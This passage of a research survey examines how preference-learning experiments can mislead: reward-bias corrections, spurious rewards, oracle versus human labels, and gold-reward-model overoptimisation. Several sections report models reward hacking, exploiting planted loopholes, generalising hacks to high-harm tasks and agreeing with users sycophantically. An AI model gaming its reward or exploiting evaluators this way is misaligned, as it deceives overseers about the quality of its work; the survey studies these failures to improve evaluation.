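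A fixed test set would not reveal the problem. If the starting model wrote the test answers, only about 2% of pairs would include an overconfident one. In the other pairs, the correction works perfectly, since long and short answers of equal quality now receive equal rewards. Comparing the reward model's scores before and after the correction would show no new fault either, because the policy's answers have changed but the reward for overconfidence has not.

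The outcome also depends on the starting model. If it gave overconfident answers once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, they would make up only about 0.5% of its answers after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by keeping the reward model, correction, test set and true reward the same and varying only the starting policy. In one of their cases the correction succeeds, in another it succeeds but strengthens a different bias, in a third it replaces one bias with another and brings no benefit, and in a fourth it overcorrects. All four cases get the same score on any measure computed on the fixed test set, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response in it.

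They also produced the effect in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a published reward model using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty of three different strengths, including zero, and ran each setting four times. Between no penalty and the strongest penalty, the following changed:

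| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so checking only that test and length would have missed the changes in confidence and TriviaQA accuracy. Both stayed at their original levels in training without the length penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

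The experiment measures true quality by factual accuracy, so it doesn't show which policy people would prefer. It also doesn't separate the effect of overconfidence on accuracy from the effect of writing less.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting bias and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this problem out. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, although in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the methods. Another twelve reported improvements in trained policies but did not track whether other biases had grown.

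One of the re-tested methods is meant to remove the relationship between reward and length. On a standard set of prompts, it cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four correlated more strongly with length than before.

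Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and examining its responses. The optimisation can be a short training run or *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They advise using at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness. The check still covers only the biases that someone thought to measure.

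This is a particular problem for experiments with synthetic rewards. If researchers build a simulated reward by adding a length bonus to true quality, removing the bonus leaves only true quality, so the correction is bound to look good. A simulation needs at least two faults to show whether one replaces the other after a correction.

### Gains that belong to the base model

An improvement after training may also have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with a series of increasingly uninformative rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where its accuracy was 49.4% before this training.

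| A response earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it contained an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, even though coin tosses carry no information about mathematics. The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that rewards of this kind often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Many researchers had been testing new rewards mainly on Qwen models, so they could have reported large gains that almost any reward would have produced.

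Random rewards can change a model even though they push it in opposite directions equally often. Shao and colleagues trace this to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the probability of a token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 85% has a lower limit of 68% and an upper limit of 102%. If its probability drops below 68%, further pushes downwards have no effect, but pushes upwards still do. The upper limit never blocks pushes upwards, because no probability can exceed 100%. On balance, random rewards therefore make already likely tokens even likelier. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, both of which it can reach, so the effects of the two limits roughly cancel.

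Whether training on uninformative rewards helps depends on what the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, much more often than those without. After training on uninformative rewards, the model used code in more than 90% of its solutions.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation with a keyword reward, which was 1 if a response contained the word "python" and 0 otherwise. Within 20 training steps, more than 99% of the model's solutions used code, and its accuracy rose. Other model families gained little from the same reward. When the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers by promising to use Python, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points. The keyword reward was useful because it changed one specific habit, which let the researchers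 test whether that habit caused the gain without assuming that the word "python" makes an answer good.

Wu and colleagues propose instead that Qwen had seen the test problems before. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the rate was 0% for both models. In this account, random rewards helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

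To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it. Shao and colleagues' results on a 2025 maths competition, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, agree with this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

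The evidence that Qwen had memorised many of the problems is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that memorisation explains the whole effect. Long calculations differ from the word problems in MATH-500 in other ways, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that uninformative rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never used code. Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that such rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, treats the cause as an open question, with clipping, contamination and the strength of the base model as competing explanations.

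Some of the gain may also be measurement error. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the standard formatting around each question. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' reported accuracies with official and standardised results.

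All of these explanations attribute much of the gain to the base model or the test. This matters for preference training too, because researchers who use only one base model can easily credit their reward with an improvement that other rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families. A run with random rewards would be another safeguard that takes little extra compute, and would serve the same purpose as the length-only reward in Singhal and colleagues' study.

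*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards as a way to find out how much ability a base model already has before it receives feedback on correctness. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction prompted useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

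### Rewards built to be gamed

Researchers also deliberately write rules with loopholes to study *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. This lets them know in advance what counts as cheating. With real human feedback, it can be hard to tell whether a policy has found a loophole or a style that people like.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) uses 8,993 such tasks, all written by a language model. The tasks vary in how much harm the hack would do and whether anyone is overseeing the model. Each prompt explains how the reward will be calculated and gives enough information to work out whether a hack could succeed. A program then checks whether each response is a successful hack. After training on examples of hacks that do minor harm, models also hacked much more often on tasks where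 the harm was serious.

People's only role in this study was to check the tasks. They found that 88% of the scenarios with a loophole worked as intended, compared with 64% of those without one, so *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking* relies mainly on the scenarios with loopholes.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* also finds that models that exploit flaws in their training can later exploit different flaws in other tasks. In one example, a model chooses to agree with a claim because the user already does.

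Both studies support the conclusion that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it, but they differ in how the model learns to hack. Training a model on worked examples of hacking does not show that it would discover the hacks itself. The second study partly addresses this limitation by finding that hacking can also emerge and generalise when a model simply optimises its reward on certain datasets.

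It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary training. Human raters don't usually tell the model their scoring rule, so it has to infer their weaknesses from the rewards it receives. Tasks that state the rule in the prompt show what a model does once it knows about a loophole, but not how easily it would find one in people's judgments.

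## In control tasks, do simulated teachers and people produce the same results?

Researchers can test synthetic preferences most directly in simulated robot tasks and video games, because these already have a programmed reward, such as a game's score. They can train the same method once on labels computed from that reward and once on labels from people. In most comparisons, the two resulting policies earn similar amounts of the programmed reward. Few studies have tried several methods with both kinds of labels, so it is less certain that simulated labels would lead a researcher to choose the same method as human labels would.

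### The oracle teacher

The usual simulated teacher is an *oracle*, also called a scripted teacher, which prefers the clip with the higher total programmed reward. Some versions declare a tie when the totals are exactly equal. A clip that earns 20.1 beats one that earns 20.0 as decisively as it beats one that earns 0. Lee and colleagues say it is unrealistic to evaluate only with this ideal teacher, so their benchmark adds faults to it.

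The oracle also ignores anything that the reward formula leaves out. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a task in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The oracle prefers a clip in which the robot is closer to the goal but has flipped over, while the human teacher prefers one in which it is farther away but upright.

### Comparisons from 2017 and 2018

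Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 human choices, and compared them with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 choices from an oracle. Depending on the task, the 700 human choices were worth about 350 to 700 of the oracle's.

The exception was Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. Human labels did significantly better there because the raters followed a different rule from the oracle. Their instructions told them to look first for a robot standing upright, and to use speed only to break ties. A robot that has learned to stand can more easily learn to walk, so these labels rewarded a useful intermediate step, a technique known as *reward shaping*. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

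These results are less precise than they look, because each human curve is a single run, while each oracle curve averages five. One of the researchers also did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the programmed rewards because a person watching a video cannot see torque. This was sensible, but it made the oracle more like a human rater than it would have been with the original reward.

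On most of the seven Atari games, policies trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as well as policies trained on 3,300 oracle labels. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting policy beat one trained directly on the game's score.

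Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the comparison on nine games, but started each policy from an expert's recorded play. Human labels and the oracle's labels gave similar results in most games. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider.

Ibarz and colleagues found two reasons why human labels gave different results from the oracle's. First, the raters mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to the oracle's labels, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Second, the raters rewarded something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the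 restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive.

Adding random errors to an oracle's labels can simulate the first cause but not the second. The effect of the second is also hard to predict. Rewarding intermediate steps improved results in Ant and Enduro but worsened them in Pong.

### A larger study of three walking tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback between steps 10,000 and 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority vote became the label. The reward model learned from 100 of these pairs per round, 1,000 in total. The whole study used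 2,033 participants and about 280,000 judgments.

The table shows normalised returns, averaged over ten random seeds. A normalised return is the programmed reward a policy earned, divided by what a policy trained directly on that reward earned at the same stage. A value of 1 means learning from preferences did equally well.

| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
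| After the first round only (separate test) | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because people and the oracle labelled the same pairs. In later rounds, the clips differed because each policy had learned different behaviour. People's labels gave better results in the first round on all three tasks. This advantage did not last, since the scores up to step 190,000 differ by no more than 0.02.

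Metcalf and colleagues think people did better at first because they could call a tie. Early in training the walker mostly flails, and neither clip shows anything like walking. People often called these pairs ties, while the oracle always picked a winner, which may have taught the reward model to score meaningless differences. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would need an oracle that declares a tie whenever two clips' total rewards are close.

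Label agreement poorly predicted the difference in return. In the first round, the majority vote matched the oracle on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running, yet running had the smallest difference in return. Some of the mismatch must come from ties, because the oracle always picks a winner.

### Why did human labels do worse later?

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to choose between clips once the policy is close to the target behaviour. Two clips of competent walking look much the same to a viewer, but the oracle can still rank them if their rewards differ by a fraction of a point.

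Some of their data count against this explanation. Agreement between participants rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, measured by Fleiss' κ (read like Cohen's κ, but for any number of raters). If the pairs had become harder to judge, agreement should probably have fallen. Participants agreed most often about standing, where their labels eventually did worst compared with the oracle's.

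Overoptimisation may also explain part of the gap, which opened after step 190,000, when the labels stopped but training continued for another 310,000 steps. Until then, each new round of labels could correct errors in the reward model that the policy had started to exploit. Once those corrections ended, the reward model learned from people may have been easier to exploit than the one learned from the simulated teacher. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking in their Atari games only when they froze the reward model. Collecting labels until the end of training would help to separate the two explanations.

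Keeping only the pairs that people agree on does not seem to help. In a test after the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave returns of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for pairs chosen at random.

### Do these results justify developing methods with an oracle?

Metcalf and colleagues write in their abstract that the results "justify the use of synthetic labellers" for developing methods and testing their components. They are more cautious in their closing section, where they warn that conclusions based on synthetic labels may not generalise to people, but say that the conclusions probably do generalise until the final round of feedback.

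The study supports only the narrower claim that an oracle gives a reasonable estimate of one method's programmed score while feedback continues. The comparison favours the oracle, because the score comes from the same formula as the oracle's labels. If people had taught the walker to stand in a way they liked but that scored poorly under the formula, the study would have counted this as a failure. The formula is also an imperfect measure of the task. In Metcalf and colleagues' example of walking, the policy trained by people was running, with both feet off the ground at once, yet the walking policies earned 80% of the reference return late in training. Asking people to judge the finished policies would have shown which they preferred.

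A more important limitation is that this study tested only one way of learning from preferences, so it can't show whether an oracle and people would rank two methods in the same order. That matters because developing a method means choosing between alternatives. Christiano and colleagues had left the same gap in 2017. They tested components of their method, such as how it chose which clips to show, by removing them one at a time, but they used only synthetic labels in those tests.

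The labels were also unusually clean, because a majority vote of 50 people removes much of the noise that labels from one rater per pair would contain.

### Comparing several methods with both kinds of label

Kim and colleagues provide a small test of ranking agreement by comparing three reward models. The simplest scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The second also takes into account what happened earlier in the clip. The third, their own Preference Transformer, does this too but gives some moments more weight than others. They trained each model on oracle labels and on human labels, then used its rewards to train policies *offline*, meaning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Policy scores are averages over four datasets per group and eight runs per dataset.

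| Tasks | Labels from | Simple model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the maze and robot-arm tasks, the methods rank in the same order with simulated teachers as with people, though the Preference Transformer's lead in the maze is smaller with simulated teachers. In locomotion, the model with memory performs best with simulated teachers, but the Preference Transformer performs best with people.

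This reversal depends on one noisy dataset, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. Scores on it varied by around 30 to 40 points between runs of the same method. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer comes first and the simple model last with both kinds of label. The researchers provided the human labels themselves, and they knew what their method was designed to capture.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, used a more realistic source of labels, a team of about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They showed the workers examples labelled by experts and discarded labels from anyone who fell below a threshold of accuracy. They combined two reward models, a simple network and a transformer, with three standard offline algorithms. These are the average scores on nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each:

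| Training algorithm | Oracle labels, simple network | Oracle labels, transformer | Crowd labels, simple network | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

The oracle gives the right order and nearly the right scores for IQL and CQL, but the wrong order by a wide margin for TD3BC. A researcher who relied on the oracle would have chosen TD3BC with the simple network, which scored highest with oracle labels, and lost 23 points on switching to crowd labels.

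Yuan and colleagues also report averages for maze navigation and for a robot hand, which gives nine combinations of algorithm and task group. The transformer beats the simple network in four of the nine with oracle labels and in eight of the nine with crowd labels. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results from Kim and colleagues tend in the same direction. A plausible reason is that the oracle adds up rewards moment by moment, which is also how the simple network models preferences, whereas a person may react to a single event such as a fall. (Another proposal is that people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.) Tests with an oracle may therefore understate the benefit of methods designed to model people more realistically.

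Human labels can also do better when a good reward is hard to write. In three simulated driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that policies succeeded in 71% of attempts with crowd labels, 63% with oracle labels, and 70% when trained directly on a programmed reward with eight components. Nearly all of the crowd's advantage over the oracle came from turning left across traffic and from cruising. In the Atari game Breakout, policies trained on crowd labels scored 33.5, compared with 3.0 for oracle labels, although Breakout was one of the games in which Ibarz and colleagues had found human labels clearly worse. The two studies used different training methods, so it is hard to say in general which kind of label works better, even for a single game.

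*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that its method had the best average with both human and oracle labels. However, a competing method that combined the Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse with the oracle. The paper concludes that the two kinds of teacher "should not be treated interchangeably".

An oracle also leaves out the time and effort of giving feedback. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate single clips instead of choosing between two. Their simulations gave both methods the same number of labels. But in a study with 20 participants, people gave about 14 ratings a minute and only 8.7 comparisons, so a simulation that counts labels understates the benefit of ratings to someone paying for human time. When one of the researchers did the rating, scales with three to seven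 levels worked better than a scale with eight. White and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of using so many levels consistently, which a simulated teacher does not have.

### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

On some benchmarks, human and oracle labels may give similar results because the labels make little difference. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced every reward in popular offline datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward, so the rewards contained no information about which behaviour was better.

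On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the policy scored 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the constant reward and 3,898 with a reward of zero. A random policy scored −286. On a dataset of expert behaviour for the hopping robot, the policy scored higher with the constant reward (617) than with the true one (572). In 12 of the 17 tasks, using uninformative rewards lost less than 20% of the benefit of the true reward, by Shin and colleagues' measure.

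This happens because offline algorithms stay close to the behaviour in the dataset. With a reward of zero everywhere, the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used imitates the recordings, which works well if the recordings are good. The reward mattered much more when the data were varied or came from several tasks. In a small maze where the recorded agent had moved between random destinations, the score fell from 104 with the true reward to about 56 without it.

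This weakens some of the evidence that oracle labels can replace human ones. Six of Yuan and colleagues' nine locomotion datasets use the same two robots and kinds of recording as tasks in which Shin and colleagues found losses of at most about 11%. If almost any reward works on a dataset, similar scores with oracle and human labels are weak evidence that the labels are interchangeable.

Labels can still matter on these datasets. Shin and colleagues' figures come from a different training algorithm, and TD3BC's scores clearly depended on the labels. A misleading reward can also be worse than an uninformative one, because it pulls the policy away from good recorded behaviour. On one hopping dataset, Kim and colleagues' simple reward model scored 62.8 with oracle labels but only 11.6 with human ones. A run with a constant reward would be an easy control here, as random rewards are for language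 models.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot with six participants on a maze where the reward did matter. In simulation, choosing pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed had worked best. This method also worked best with people, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the pilot is better evidence that the ranking of methods carries over to people than similar scores on a task that needs no reward.

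### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still mostly use people to check that a new method works at all. *CueLearner* (2025), a method for teaching robots through relative feedback, uses simulated oracles for its many repeated runs and people only for a final test with a real robot.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with an oracle and 75.5 with people over seven datasets. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a dataset for a two-legged walker. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use this method, but the comparison includes no competing methods, so it can't show whether methods would rank the same with an oracle as with people.

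In some human studies, the oracle also influences the human labels. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the programmed reward displayed above each one. The instructions discouraged ties and suggested using the reward when a pair was hard to judge. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But seeing the rewards probably made their labels more like an oracle's on close pairs, which Metcalf and colleagues found people often call ties.

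*CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to show a user, offers a more useful design. All 25 participants used it and two competing methods, answering six questions per task with each. In a navigation task, the median correlation between the inferred reward and the true one was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 and 0.38 for the others. To avoid tiring the participants, the researchers left out a fourth method, which they chose because it had performed about as well as one of the others in simulation. The study therefore could not test whether those two methods would also perform similarly with people.

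## What does an experiment miss when a reward model plays the human?

Chatbot requests don't come with a programmed score that researchers can treat as the truth, as simulated robots and video games do. Many experiments on text therefore use a gold reward model in place of people, both to label the training data and to evaluate the final results. This lets researchers measure exactly how a policy goes wrong when its reward comes from an imperfect copy of the gold model, but they can't detect faults that people would dislike and the gold model doesn't penalize.

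### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. Their gold model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human comparisons to train language models to follow instructions. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to each prompt. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response counts as preferred.
2. A proxy reward model learns from 90,000 of these choices, without seeing the scores. The proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, compared with the gold model's 6 billion.
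3. The experimenters optimise a policy against the proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n.
4. The gold model scores the policy's responses at many points along the way.

Best-of-n doesn't retrain the policy, but picking the winner from a larger batch still moves the output further from what the model usually writes. The KL distance has a simple formula, in which log is the natural logarithm:

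KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It is 0 when n is 1, about 1.8 when n is 16 and about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. They set the starting policy's gold score to zero and found that the later scores, R, closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. (This β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

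Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so policies could safely optimise further against a larger proxy. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Penalising KL distance during training had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

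The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If experimenters divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which rests on simplifying assumptions. It fits Ibarz and colleagues' finding that reward hacking persisted in Atari games only when they froze the reward model.

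These results are a good reason to expect a similar rise and fall with people. Optimisation favours responses that the proxy overrates, whether a person or a model provided the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that several earlier studies contain anecdotal evidence of overoptimisation in training on human feedback. The fitted constants are much less likely to carry over, because they describe how well one neural network imitates another.

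### Faults that both models miss

Gao and colleagues name two gaps in their set-up. The gold and proxy models may make the same errors, in which case the gold score won't fall when the policy exploits them. The labels may also differ from what people want. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

An invented example shows how much a shared error could matter. Suppose best-of-n against a proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. Now suppose people also dislike something that neither model detects, such as a condescending tone, and that it becomes more common as optimisation continues. If this lowers people's ratings by 0.05d², their ratings follow d − 0.25d² and peak at d = 2, or about 150 responses. The last column of the table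 shows what happens if the fault lowers ratings by 0.2d² instead.

| Responses per prompt (n) | d | Gold score | People's rating, small shared fault | People's rating, large shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.75 | −0.60 |

With the small fault, a developer who used the experiment's optimum would draw about ten times too many responses. That would waste a lot of computing power but lose only 6% of the achievable quality, because the quality curve is nearly flat around its peak. The experiment's estimate of the benefit would also be a third too high, at 1.25 instead of 0.94. With the large fault, people's ratings peak at about 12 responses, and drawing 1,400 brings no improvement. The gold scores are identical in both cases, so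 the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

The same fault can do more harm in reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is one third in its formula, the gold score peaks at d = 7.4. The small fault above raised β by a quarter for people. The same increase in this formula moves the peak for people to d = 4.1, so a developer who trains until the gold score peaks loses 27% of the achievable quality.

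There is good evidence that language models share errors, though much of it comes from questions with right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If the same is true of judgments of taste, a larger gold model may be more accurate without being any more independent of the proxy.

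Reward models may also share stylistic biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that they may favor text resembling the output of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which is common in popular preference datasets. In a gold-model experiment, the proxy is also trained on the gold model's choices, so it can learn the gold model's errors even if the two have nothing else in common.

### How researchers check the gold model

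Recent papers often rely on the gold model more than these limits justify. *APLOT* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models, treats the average score from a 27-billion-parameter gold model as the "true quality" of the chosen answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model to approximate human preference scores for best-of-n with up to 405 responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a "non-synthetic setting", but it uses GPT-4o instead of people because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

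Some papers check the gold model against human choices. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), it matched 75.2% of held-out human preferences. That is about as good as could be expected, since Coste and colleagues put agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%. But the held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, not the unusual ones that optimisation produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from a mathematical analysis that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring responses, which may make up only a small part of such a test.

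Human checks can also be too small or too narrow. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen points in training. Their scores differed from the reference judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. But they followed the same rubrics as the judge, so they tested whether the judge applied the rubrics correctly, not whether people would like the responses the rubrics reward.

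### Ensembles and label noise

A popular defence against overoptimisation is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. If the models make different errors and one of them overrates a bad response, the others probably will not.

Coste and colleagues tested this using a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as the gold model. They usually trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed. They combined the proxies' scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. To imitate human inconsistency, they repeated the experiments with a quarter of the gold model's labels flipped at random.

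With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Averaging the ensemble's scores did not prevent overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented any visible overoptimisation up to 12,500 responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

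The noisy labels make this a better test, but as in the Atari experiments, flipping labels at random can't reproduce a preference that raters share. It also affects obvious and close pairs equally, whereas people are more likely to disagree on close ones.

A more basic limitation is that the gold model defined what counted as an error. An ensemble that removed every such error would, at best, copy the gold model perfectly. In the invented example, this ensemble would reduce β to zero, and the gold score would rise as long as optimisation continued. With the large shared fault, people's ratings would still follow d − 0.2d² and peak at d = 2.5. Coste and colleagues' 12,500 responses correspond to d = 2.9, so the gold score on their graph would rise throughout, even though people's ratings had begun to fall.

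Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider reward models drawn independently from the same source, for example by repeating the training with different seeds. As the ensemble grows, the policy that best trades off the ensemble's average score against KL distance approaches the policy for the source's average reward. The remaining difference in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of reward models. The limit is the ideal policy if the models' errors cancel out, but if they share a bias, the limiting policy optimises that bias too. Measuring disagreement doesn't solve this either, because it cannot identify errors that every judge endorses (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

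Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their dialogue and summarisation reward models on human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models on general text and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

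This variety made ensembles useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, policies using best-of-n with the largest single reward models had an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and those whose members had different pretraining reached 90%. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same human data, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen that data, as a judge. Its ratings also favoured ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting policy. This is direct evidence that a judge can hide overoptimisation if it was trained on the same preferences as the proxy.

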